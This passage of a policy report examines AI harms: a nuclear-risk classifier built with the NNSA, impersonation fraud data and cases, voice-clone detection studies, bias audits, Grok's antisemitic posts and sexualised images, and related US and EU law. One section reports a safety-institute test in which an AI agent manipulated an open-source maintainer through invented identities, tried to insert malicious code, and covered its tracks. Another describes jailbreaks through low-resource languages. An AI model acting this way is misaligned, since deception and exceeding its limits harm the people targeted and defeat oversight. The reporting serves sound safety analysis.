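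1. The NNSA used its red-teaming to write a list of warning signs, at a level of classification that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier.
4. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the cycle.

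Neither side had to hand over its secrets. The warning signs may still be sensitive, and Anthropic has not published them in its announcement.

In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These are good results, but the test was small. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts. The three percentages together imply that nearly three-quarters were harmful, so about 80 were harmless if the total was only slightly above 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have roughly a one in eleven chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. Anthropic called the testing preliminary.

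False alarms matter more in real use, where harmful conversations are very rare. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag almost 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten flags would be wrong.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of Claude's real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classed them as harmless discussion of current events.

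The classifier also caught harmful prompts, but the ones Anthropic describes came from its own red-teamers, who did not know the classifier was running. Their prompts were a fair blind test of whether it worked outside the artificial data, but they are not evidence that anyone else had tried to get weapons information from Claude. Nobody can count the real attempts that a classifier misses.

The scores also measure only how well the classifier recognises a dangerous conversation, not whether Claude could have given a dangerous answer. The NNSA's red-teamers were trying to find that out, but Anthropic's announcement does not report their findings.

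### Other companies and federal testing

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. Adoption is voluntary. The approach suits closed models best because people who download a model can run it without the developer's classifier.

The federal government also has a wider programme for testing frontier models, but nuclear knowledge is not its main concern. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before release. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), whether the order applies to a model depends on its hacking ability, which the government measures with a classified benchmark. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models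 remains hidden* reports that OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review. This does not show whether anyone tested Astra's nuclear knowledge.

In August 2026 Trump's advisers told developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. If Zhang and Henderson are right, the programme would exclude the models whose weights might themselves be born secret.

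FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that in 2026 the NNSA, working with Amazon Web Services, authorised its first cloud system for secret and restricted data. The system makes the agency better able to use commercial technology on secret material. But the agency set it up for a federal programme that uses AI in science, so it does not show that more companies' models will undergo nuclear tests.

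### Whether outsiders can check

Critics object that closed tests leave the public to take the word of an agency and a company. The federal testing framework is confidential, and CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say who took part. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers have attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that high-stakes AI outputs call for verifiable evidence and not just "institutional faith".

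Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute made a similar complaint about another Anthropic product, a security model that the company had withheld from the public. She said Anthropic had published no false-positive rates and had made it harder for experts to check its claims. Anthropic did publish a false-positive rate for the nuclear classifier, but outsiders don't have the prompts or warning signs they would need to repeat the test.

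Companies also have an interest in the outcome. A good score makes Claude look safe, and Anthropic both built the classifier and generated the test prompts. The NNSA's check on the labels makes the result more credible, but the agency is a partner in the project, not an independent auditor.

Defenders of secrecy can reply that publishing a test of a model's nuclear knowledge would itself disclose secrets. Attackers could learn what to look for from a list of questions a model must not answer, and a list of correct answers would be worse. The Energy Department removed even the titles of public books and articles from the Livermore report. Existing public nuclear tests of models measure other things. Scale AI's December 2026 benchmark, for example, examines how models answer questions about nuclear policy.

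The reply justifies hiding the questions and answers, but a developer could still publish the number of prompts and the rate of missed warnings in each new version without helping anyone build a bomb. Officials can also keep too much secret. The National Security Archive has appealed against the redactions in one Livermore document because they may cover information that the government had already released in another.

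A panel of outsiders with security clearances could examine what the public cannot see. In 1979, Warren offered to appoint a similar panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge to mediate the dispute over the article. At least one side did not accept, and he issued the injunction the same day. For AI, such a panel could inspect the NNSA's tests and publish its conclusions without the details. The public would still have to trust the panel, but its members would not have built the model or the classifier.

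## Impersonation: recorded fraud, incidents and listening experiments

Victims report impersonation in large numbers, so showing that it happens doesn't require a laboratory trial or a security clearance. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, received more than a million reports about impostors in 2025. Reported losses were $3.5 billion, nearly three times the 2020 figure (FTC, 2026). It is much less clear how much of these losses is due to AI.

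### The fraud figures for 2025

People reported losing nearly $1 billion to impostors posing as businesses and about $920 million to those posing as government officials. Among the fake businesses, banks accounted for the highest losses. Losses to fake officials rose 17% from 2024, while the number of reports rose 40%. A consumer alert from the FTC (2026) attributes part of that increase to text messages about unpaid road tolls. Such messages usually ask for small sums, which may be why losses grew more slowly than reports.

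These common tricks do not depend on a cloned voice. A toll message is plain text, and a customer called by a fake bank employee does not know what the real one sounds like. AI could still help impostors write better messages, or more of them, but the FTC's published totals do not separate impostors who used AI from the rest.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which takes complaints from the public, has begun to tag those related to AI. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints with this tag and losses of $893 million, about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The table shows the kinds of fraud in which impostors are most common.

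| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints tagged as AI-related | Tagged share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests to companies) | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family-emergency fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
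| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

The tag means only that a complaint refers to AI. If a woman sends money to a scammer who cloned her grandson's voice and she never suspects that AI was used, she will not mention it, so her loss goes untagged. The FBI believes many victims of investment fraud do not realise how far AI may be involved.

The tag can also include frauds that involved no AI. Somebody who invests in a fake AI trading program would naturally mention AI when reporting the fraud, even if the swindlers never used it. The FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), describes cases against companies that made false claims about AI products for earning money. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the tagged losses, so frauds that involved no AI could make up a large share of them.

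The FBI's breakdown is also incomplete. The tagged complaints in its list of crime types add up to about 13,500, almost 8,900 short of the total. The $7 million for government impersonation could therefore be more or less than what impostors took with AI's help.

A perfect count of AI use would still not measure marginal risk, because the AI tag covers the whole loss even when the gang would have defrauded the same people without AI.

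Estimates of the true total depend on how they correct for unreported fraud. The FTC cites a study in which 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony from Congress's audit office, cites a Justice Department estimate that 15% of fraud victims report to law enforcement. The first rate implies about 21 frauds for every one reported, and the second implies about seven.

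The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148 billion to online crime in 2025, about seven times what they reported to the FBI. The group puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is also about seven times the FBI's figure, so the estimate seems to have all the same flaws as the tag. The group also appears to assume that people report AI fraud as often as any other kind, although victims may find it harder to notice.

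Adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI. Bagdoyan found that the US government has no overall estimate of scams and that its agencies have not agreed on a definition. The audit office recommended producing an overall estimate and a common definition, but the FBI disagreed.

### Arup, New Hampshire and Marco Rubio

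Individual cases show more clearly what AI contributed. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video meeting with fake versions of the finance chief and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

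Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had made the video beforehand from public footage, so the fake colleagues probably did not have to hold a real conversation. When Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the victim, the police had made no arrests.

This is unusually good evidence of marginal risk, because the employee was suspicious of an ordinary fraudulent message until the fake video overcame that suspicion. The loss was almost as large as the $30 million total for all of the FBI's tagged complaints about business email compromise in 2025, so one or two big cases can change such totals greatly.

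On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received an automated call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with commercial software. Kramer said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Biden won the primary, and there is no reliable count of the voters who stayed home because of the call.

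The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the number that the calls came from. That was already illegal before voice cloning existed. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million to settle its own case. State prosecutors charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. His defence argued, among other things, that Biden had not declared himself a candidate in that primary.

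In June 2025 somebody imitated Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style to contact three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voice messages for at least two of them on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The State Department warned its diplomats in early July that the impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts. Officials said the attempt was unsuccessful, and the department had not publicly identified a culprit when the news came out.

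The Rubio case caused no known financial loss. If the impostor had obtained secrets, the damage would not have appeared in fraud statistics. The FBI had already issued an alert in May 2025 about people posing as senior officials, and it issued another in December because the messages were still coming.

### An agent with invented identities

In July 2026 an AI model itself acted as an impostor. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of seven models when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, which is software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

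The agent researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes. It then created several fake online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

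AISI had asked the agent to solve a security exercise and had not told it to deceive anyone. But AISI had also given it open internet access, switched off the developer's filters against hacking, and set no rule against manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear unsolvable by permitted means. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because the agent also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions.

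AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one sustained effort by one agent, so the count is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. AISI is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not a simulation.

The fake identities in this account appear to be invented people, so this was not impersonation in the strict sense of posing as a real person or organisation. The maintainer, like the Arup employee, still faced several apparent colleagues all urging the same thing. In this case, however, no human fraudster chose the target or planned the approach.

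The account comes from the organisation that designed the test, and AISI declined interview requests from Scientific American. However, AISI published a technical report and plans to have METR conduct an independent review.

### Listening experiments

Incidents that reach the news are a biased sample, because people can't report a fake they didn't notice and few report one that failed immediately. Experiments can measure more directly how well people tell a cloned voice from a real one.

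Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London played recordings to 529 people for *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023). The listeners spotted artificial speech 73% of the time, with similar results in English and Mandarin, and hearing examples beforehand helped only a little. But the researchers used only one speaker per language, and speech-generation software has improved since.

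In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), Nadine Lavan and colleagues used newer commercial software. Their listeners judged 58% of the cloned voices and 62% of the real ones to be human. In a test with equal numbers of each, these rates would give an accuracy of 52%, hardly better than guessing. Artificial voices that did not copy a particular person were easier to detect, and listeners judged only 41% of them to be human.

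A fraudster who poses as someone the victim knows needs a voice that sounds human and sounds like that person. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid tested both qualities in AI voice clones in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025). Participants thought a clone and a recording of the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.

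Fake voices were harder to detect in these studies than in a real fraud in some ways, and easier in others. Participants heard short clips of strangers, whereas a grandmother has known her grandson's voice for years and can ask the caller a question. But participants also knew that some voices were fake and could listen calmly, while a fraud victim has no such warning and may be frightened and on a poor telephone line.

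Participants in the studies also received no requests for money, so a detection rate of 60% does not mean that 40% of scam calls succeed. The experiments are good evidence that people should not rely on the sound of a voice to check who is calling, but they provide no estimate of how much more money scammers make by cloning voices.

### Who can be made responsible

Several parties, each subject to different rules, can contribute to a fraud that uses a cloned voice. A developer builds the model, a company sells it as a tool, a fraudster uses it, and a telephone company or online platform carries the cloned audio.

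| Party | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | FTC Impersonation Rule | In force since April 2024 |
| Caller and telephone company | FCC ruling on AI voices; older rules on caller identification | Ruling issued in February 2024 |
| Online platform | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Law since May 2025; removal duty since May 2026 |
| Seller of cloning tools | Extension of the FTC rule; NO FAKES bill | Both still proposals |
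| Developer of the AI system | Transparency duties in the EU AI Act | Due to start in August 2026 under the Act as passed |

The Impersonation Rule forbids posing as a government body or a business, or falsely claiming a connection with one. The FTC can seek refunds for victims and penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. By June 2026 it had brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for consumers, about 2% of one year's reported losses to impostors. In April 2026 it accused Innovative Partners of posing as the government and large insurers to sell health plans. The FTC does not mention AI in its summary of that case, and the rule applies whether or not AI is used.

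A scammer who poses as the victim's grandson breaks ordinary fraud laws but not the FTC's impersonation rule. In February 2024 the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover impersonating individuals. The proposal would also make companies liable for supplying goods or services that they know, or have reason to know, people will use for unlawful impersonation. In its June 2026 announcement the FTC still described the rule as covering government agencies and businesses, which suggests that the extension has not taken effect.

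Many fraudsters are abroad. The FTC told Congress that international cases are difficult and expensive, and that civil penalties do not always deter people who are willing to commit crimes. It therefore pursues companies that give foreign fraudsters access to American customers. It reached a $5 million settlement with Paddle, a payment processor that it accused of serving fake technical-support firms, and has sent more than 30 warning letters to internet telephone companies.

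The same strategy could apply to companies that sell voice cloning. More than 75,000 people signed a petition asking the FTC to hold them accountable, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*. In 2025 the organisation had examined six cloning products and found that four had no meaningful technical check on whether the speaker had consented. Cloning also has good uses, such as restoring speech to people who have lost it, so much would depend on when a seller has "reason to know" that a customer is a fraudster. Sellers that never ask about consent would find it harder to claim ignorance.

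The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right to control digital copies of their voice and appearance. It would apply to people who make or publish unauthorised copies and to sellers of products designed mainly to make them. Platforms would have to remove copies after a complaint. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so callers need prior consent to use them in robocalls, according to a summary by ScamVerify, a scam-detection company. The ruling closed a possible gap in the Act, a much older law on automated calls, and lets authorities act against AI-voiced robocalls made without consent, even if they can't prove fraud.

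The ruling has been less secure since June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's interpretation of that law. A court could still reach the same conclusion, since "artificial" is a natural word for a synthetic voice. But the ruling does not cover a fake video meeting like the one at Arup.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, which mostly depict women and girls. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not cover impersonating a finance director or cloning a politician's voice.

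Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. A fraudster will ignore the disclosure rule, so the benefit depends mainly on the marking. To be useful, the mark would have to survive a telephone line or a re-recording, and a bank or telephone company would have to check for it.

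### Small models and rules for the largest

Critics of using impersonation to justify rules for frontier models argue that fraudsters do not need such models, and they are right about the cloning itself. F5-TTS, an open program that Yushen Chen, Zhikang Niu and colleagues released in 2024, copies a voice from a few seconds of speech. They trained it for just over a week on eight graphics processors. Even with the chips running at maximum speed throughout, training would have taken roughly 2 × 10^21 operations, about one 50,000th of the 10^26 threshold in the American laws.

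Caution at the largest companies does little to limit the supply of voice-cloning tools. OpenAI announced a voice-cloning model in March 2024 but withheld it from general release because of the risk of misuse, while other companies were already selling similar products. Rules on sellers also have limited effect for open models because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, developers cannot monitor copies that people run on their own computers.

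Rules can avoid this problem by applying to what a system does, whatever its size. The EU's marking duty covers voice generators of any size, including open-source systems. The FTC's proposed extension would depend on what a supplier knew about its customers, not on computing power.

The critics' argument covers the other parts of the fraud less fully, since voice cloning is only one of them. The FBI describes investment swindlers who use AI to generate thousands of different conversations with potential victims, and others who use chatbots to write emails in a chief executive's style. General-purpose language models can do both. But a fraudster may not need the newest model, because older open models can also write a persuasive email, and rules for future frontier models would not remove those older ones.

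The AISI incident is the clearest exception. The agent had to find its targets, invent people to influence them and change its approach when challenged. Both models that acted outside the limits were among the most capable of their time. If such agents began running frauds on their own, safeguards at frontier developers could prevent losses that a rule on voice cloning would not. The $1 billion threshold in the American definitions would still exclude most such frauds.

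## Harms to particular communities: audits, surveys and incident reports

A job applicant whom a model marks down because of his surname will probably never find out, since he sees only his own rejection. Researchers therefore look for this kind of harm with audits, giving a model cases that differ only in the group a person seems to belong to. Surveys and incident reports cover other harms, such as fraud against older people or a chatbot that starts insulting Jews.

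### Three meanings of harm to a community

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes three levels of harm to people: harm to individuals, such as the loss of rights, safety or income; harm to groups or communities, such as discrimination; and harm to society, such as the loss of broad participation in democracy. It adds that a system can harm communities that do not use it.

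These levels describe who suffers but not how the harm comes about. The phrase "harm to communities" runs together three different processes:

- unequal treatment, when a model gives members of a group worse decisions or worse service, or repeats stereotypes about them;
- attacks on a group, when people use a model to insult, threaten, defraud or sexually humiliate its members;
- weaker safeguards, when a model's protections fail more often in a group's language or culture.

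Weaker safeguards for one community can also hurt people outside it. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Telugu, the people harmed may not speak Telugu.

Unequal treatment takes several forms. In *Sociotechnical Harms*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 pieces of computing research and distinguished allocative harms (unequal access to jobs or loans), quality-of-service harms (systems that work worse for some people) and representational harms (harmful portrayals of people), among others. An audit's finding of one of these harms is not necessarily evidence of the others.

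Unequal treatment raises the baseline problem again. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume on generative AI, notes that any claim of harm assumes a situation that the model made worse, and that people disagree about the right comparison when the harm is a gap between groups. In a 2004 American experiment, fictitious applicants with white-sounding names got about 50% more replies from employers than equally qualified ones with Black-sounding names. Suppose an employer replaced such recruiters with a model that favoured white-sounding names by 10%. The model would harm Black applicants compared with equal treatment, but help them compared with the recruiters.

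NIST avoids the dispute by choosing examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would without an AI system. By that standard, the employer's model would not count as harmful, though it might still violate discrimination law. The standard also leaves out correlated failures. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can apply to another company, but that helps little if every company uses the same model.

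### A matched-prompt audit, step by step

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested whether language models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English. They adapted a technique from linguistics in which people hear two dialects and judge the speakers. With a model, the audit goes as follows:

1. The researchers take a social media post in African American English and a translation into standard American English. One post begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".
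2. They put each version into the same unfinished sentence, which says that a person who talks like this "tends to be". Nothing in it mentions race.
3. They record how probable the model considers each possible next word, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
4. They compare the two probabilities, then repeat the test with many posts and several wordings of the sentence.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.2% after the dialect version of a post and 0.1% after the translation. The ratio is 2, but a single pair could differ by chance. A researcher can average the logarithms of the ratios over all the pairs, so that a doubling in one pair cancels out a halving in another. If the average is clearly above zero, the model associates the dialect with laziness. The content of the posts cannot explain the result, because both versions mean the same thing.

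Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 such pairs. They also ran the test on unmatched posts, because real job applicants differ in what they write about as well as how they write, and got similar results. They tested 12 versions of five models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

Three of the older models associated the dialect with words such as "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which Americans had also picked to describe African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, but associated the dialect only with negative ones.

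The prejudice also affected decisions. The models matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a post by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the dialect speakers and 62.1% of the others. In cases where the defendant had committed murder, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for dialect speakers and 22.8% for the others. These differences show that dialect alone could lead a model to a harsher decision, but the percentages do not predict real verdicts, because no court tries people on the strength of one post.

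Hofmann and colleagues concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing did not explain the stereotypes, after testing the models on other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and on deliberately garbled text. They also found that larger models understood African American English better but showed more hidden prejudice. Training with human feedback made GPT-3.5's open statements about African Americans more favourable than its predecessor's but did not significantly change the hidden associations.

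This last result matters most for regulation, because a developer that tested only with questions naming a race would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. But all of these models are several generations old, so the figures don't describe what companies sell today.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

However, in a more recent hiring audit, *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found little or no bias by race or ethnicity in any of the four models they tested. They gave the models 210 résumés for 14 kinds of job, changed the applicants' names while keeping the qualifications the same, and had experts from the relevant professions check the materials.

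They also looked for bias by caste, the hereditary ranking that still affects work and marriage in much of South Asia, using surnames associated with castes that India's constitution protects. Again, they found little or no bias.

Other audits found different results. Roy and colleagues cite a large experiment from 2025 in which several models gave higher scores to applicants with women's names and lower scores to those with Black men's names. The gaps were small, roughly one to three percentage points in the chance of being hired. In India, one 2025 study found that models shortlisted applicants with dominant-caste names more often, while another changed the names in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

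Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers posed the question. Roy and colleagues found that when they asked a model to choose between two résumés, the order significantly changed its choice. If an auditor always put the Dalit applicant second (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy), a model that merely preferred whichever résumé came first would look prejudiced, so a careful auditor runs every pair in both orders. Roy and colleagues mention a 2026 audit in which order effects and ties were as large as the differences between groups.

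Roy and colleagues detected no bias in response to names, but they did not test dialect, so their result does not refute the earlier finding on dialect. Names are an obvious place to look for bias, and developers have had years to train it away. Hofmann and colleagues argued that bias triggered by subtler cues can survive such training. Gaps of one or two percentage points are also easy to miss without a very large sample, though they would affect many people if a model screened millions of applications.

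Caste had a much stronger effect on judgments about marriage. *Sima AIunty* (2026) reports an audit of five model families, including GPT, Gemini and the Indian model BharatGPT, using real profiles from matrimonial services. The researchers varied each candidate's caste and income and asked the model to rate the match from the viewpoint of a bride or groom of a stated caste. Matches within a caste scored up to about 30% higher on average than matches between castes. Scores generally fell as the distance between the two castes grew, and Dalit candidates received an additional penalty.

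It is less clear what the models did wrong, because the researchers asked about social acceptance, among other things. Many families do object to marriages between castes, so a model could give a low score by correctly predicting this prejudice. But a matchmaking service that ranked candidates by these scores would show Dalits to fewer people, whatever the reason for the low scores. The marriage and hiring audits are compatible, since a model that has learned a stereotype may use it in one task and not in another.

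### Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it began posting antisemitic messages. Some praised Hitler, some linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people, and in others Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed posts and apologised. It said a change to the software around the model had made Grok echo the extreme views of users it was answering, and that the change had been live for about 16 hours.

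Some users had deliberately provoked the chatbot, but nobody had to bypass its safeguards. xAI said the underlying model had not changed. A safety test of the model before its release would probably have missed the problem, so a rule against such incidents would also have to cover changes made to a product after release.

The second episode was more clearly an attack on people. From late December 2025, users of X asked Grok to undress women, and in some cases children, in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. Extrapolating from a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first restricted the feature to paying subscribers and then said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.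 Authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

Programs that remove clothes from photographs had existed for years, so Grok's marginal risk came from convenience. It was built into the network where the women had posted their pictures, and it published the results where their acquaintances could see them. Unlike the open image models that Kapoor and colleagues examined, Grok's image service was closed, so xAI could have stopped the abuse on the first day.

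In comments to the US AI Safety Institute, the advocacy group CDT and the research institute Data & Society pointed out that such images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people. They concluded that a developer cannot treat misuse and discrimination as separate subjects.

### Fraud against migrants and older people

There is much less evidence that AI has made fraud worse for particular communities. Fraud affected some communities more than others long before chatbots. In a 2011 Federal Trade Commission survey, about 17% of African Americans and 13% of Hispanic people had recently been victims, compared with 9% of non-Hispanic white people. In the agency's complaint data, older people report losing money less often than younger adults do, but they typically lose more when it happens.

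Some frauds target migrants, with callers posing as immigration officers, lawyers who can arrange papers, or police from the victim's home country. A language model could help such callers by writing fluently in the victim's first language, which used to require an accomplice who spoke it. This is a plausible source of added harm, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often it happens. Complaint figures would probably understate it, because people who fear deportation have a strong reason not to contact the authorities.

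### Safeguards in other languages and cultures

In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise on cultural bias. Experts from nine Asian countries questioned four language models in English and in their own languages, looking for stereotypes that testers from outside the region might not recognise. They found biased answers about subjects such as gender, ethnicity and religion, in both English and the regional languages. Because the participants were looking for failures, their results don't indicate how often an ordinary user would notice such bias.

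Models can also be less likely to refuse harmful requests in languages other than English. In 2023 American researchers translated such requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and GPT-4 answered most of them. This method works less well on later models, but the gap between languages has not closed everywhere. In 2025 government AI safety institutes from several countries jointly tested two open models in ten languages, including French, Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, by an amount that varied with the language and the type of harm. The institutes also found that people still needed to check an AI grader's marks, so a developer that relies on automatic grading may misjudge its own safeguards.

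A filter can also fail by blocking too much, so stricter filters would not solve the whole problem. CDT and Data & Society cite research in which automated filters disproportionately removed images of LGBTQ+ people. Hofmann and colleagues cite several studies in which software mistook African American English for hate speech. A developer that made its filter more sensitive for everyone might protect a community from abuse while silencing some of its members. To notice this, the developer would have to measure missed abuse and false alarms separately for each group.

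### Discrimination law and the orders of 2025

Much of the law on unequal treatment is older than AI. American civil rights law forbids employers to treat people differently because of race, sex, religion or certain other characteristics. It also forbids some practices with a "disparate impact", meaning they look neutral but exclude one group more than others without a sufficient business reason.

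Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) separates illegal harms from those that are typically legal but seem unfair. The first group includes a hiring tool that rejects people by year of birth, and the second includes one that favours applicants who live near the workplace and so excludes people of colour. The classification can depend on the legal regime. Prejudice against a dialect is a similar case. No American employment statute protects a dialect as such, so a rejected applicant would probably have to argue that the tool had a disparate impact by race.

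That argument has lost much of its federal support. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided to close pending complaints that relied on them. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and individuals can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge let job applicants aged 40 and over jointly pursue a disparate-impact claim against Workday, which sells recruitment software. The continuing case also tests whether a software company can be responsible alongside the employers that use its product.

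A second order, issued in July 2025 on "woke AI", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts answers. The order applies to government purchases and does not legalise discrimination. An adjustment that makes a model rate two equally qualified applicants equally is hard to describe as untruthful, but a company that wants federal contracts now has some reason to avoid advertising such adjustments.

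Caste shows another gap, because discrimination law protects only the groups it lists. Seattle banned caste discrimination in 2023, but Governor Newsom vetoed a similar California bill that year, partly because he thought existing law already banned such discrimination.

### Colorado's retreat from a duty to prevent discrimination

In 2024 Colorado went further than any other American state by requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That duty never took effect. xAI challenged the law, and on April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that drops the duty (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

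The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. An employer that uses such a tool must tell applicants. If it rejects someone, it must explain within 30 days, in plain language, what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

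The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's pending challenge could delay it.

These rights help an applicant whom a tool rejected because of a mistake in his file. They are less useful against a bias that affects thousands of decisions, because each applicant receives an explanation of only his own case. The law does not require anyone to compare results between groups. It also excludes scores and predictions from the right to correction, so an applicant cannot demand a new score by arguing that the model underrates people like him.

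Human review may not catch the prejudice either. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. Colorado tries to prevent this by requiring a trained reviewer who looks at the main evidence and "does not default to the system output".

Colorado's older ban on discrimination still applies. Under the new law, courts divide liability between developers and the organisations that use their tools according to each one's share of the fault. A developer is liable only if the organisation used the tool as the developer intended or advertised, and neither side can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other.

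The law mostly does not cover general-purpose chatbots, provided that nobody markets or configures them for such decisions and their terms of use forbid that use. If a recruiter ignores those terms and pastes résumés into a chatbot, the employer may be liable for any discrimination, but the developer will not be liable under this law.

### The European approach

The EU addresses the same harms in several laws. The AI Act treats systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Their developers must check training data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and public bodies and some companies that use the systems must assess the effect on fundamental rights. These duties do not apply yet. For the largest general-purpose models, the Code of Practice lets each company decide whether to treat discrimination as a systemic risk. The European Commission's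 investigation of Grok's images relies on the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, because X distributed the images as well as supplying the tool.

### Whether these harms belong in frontier-model law

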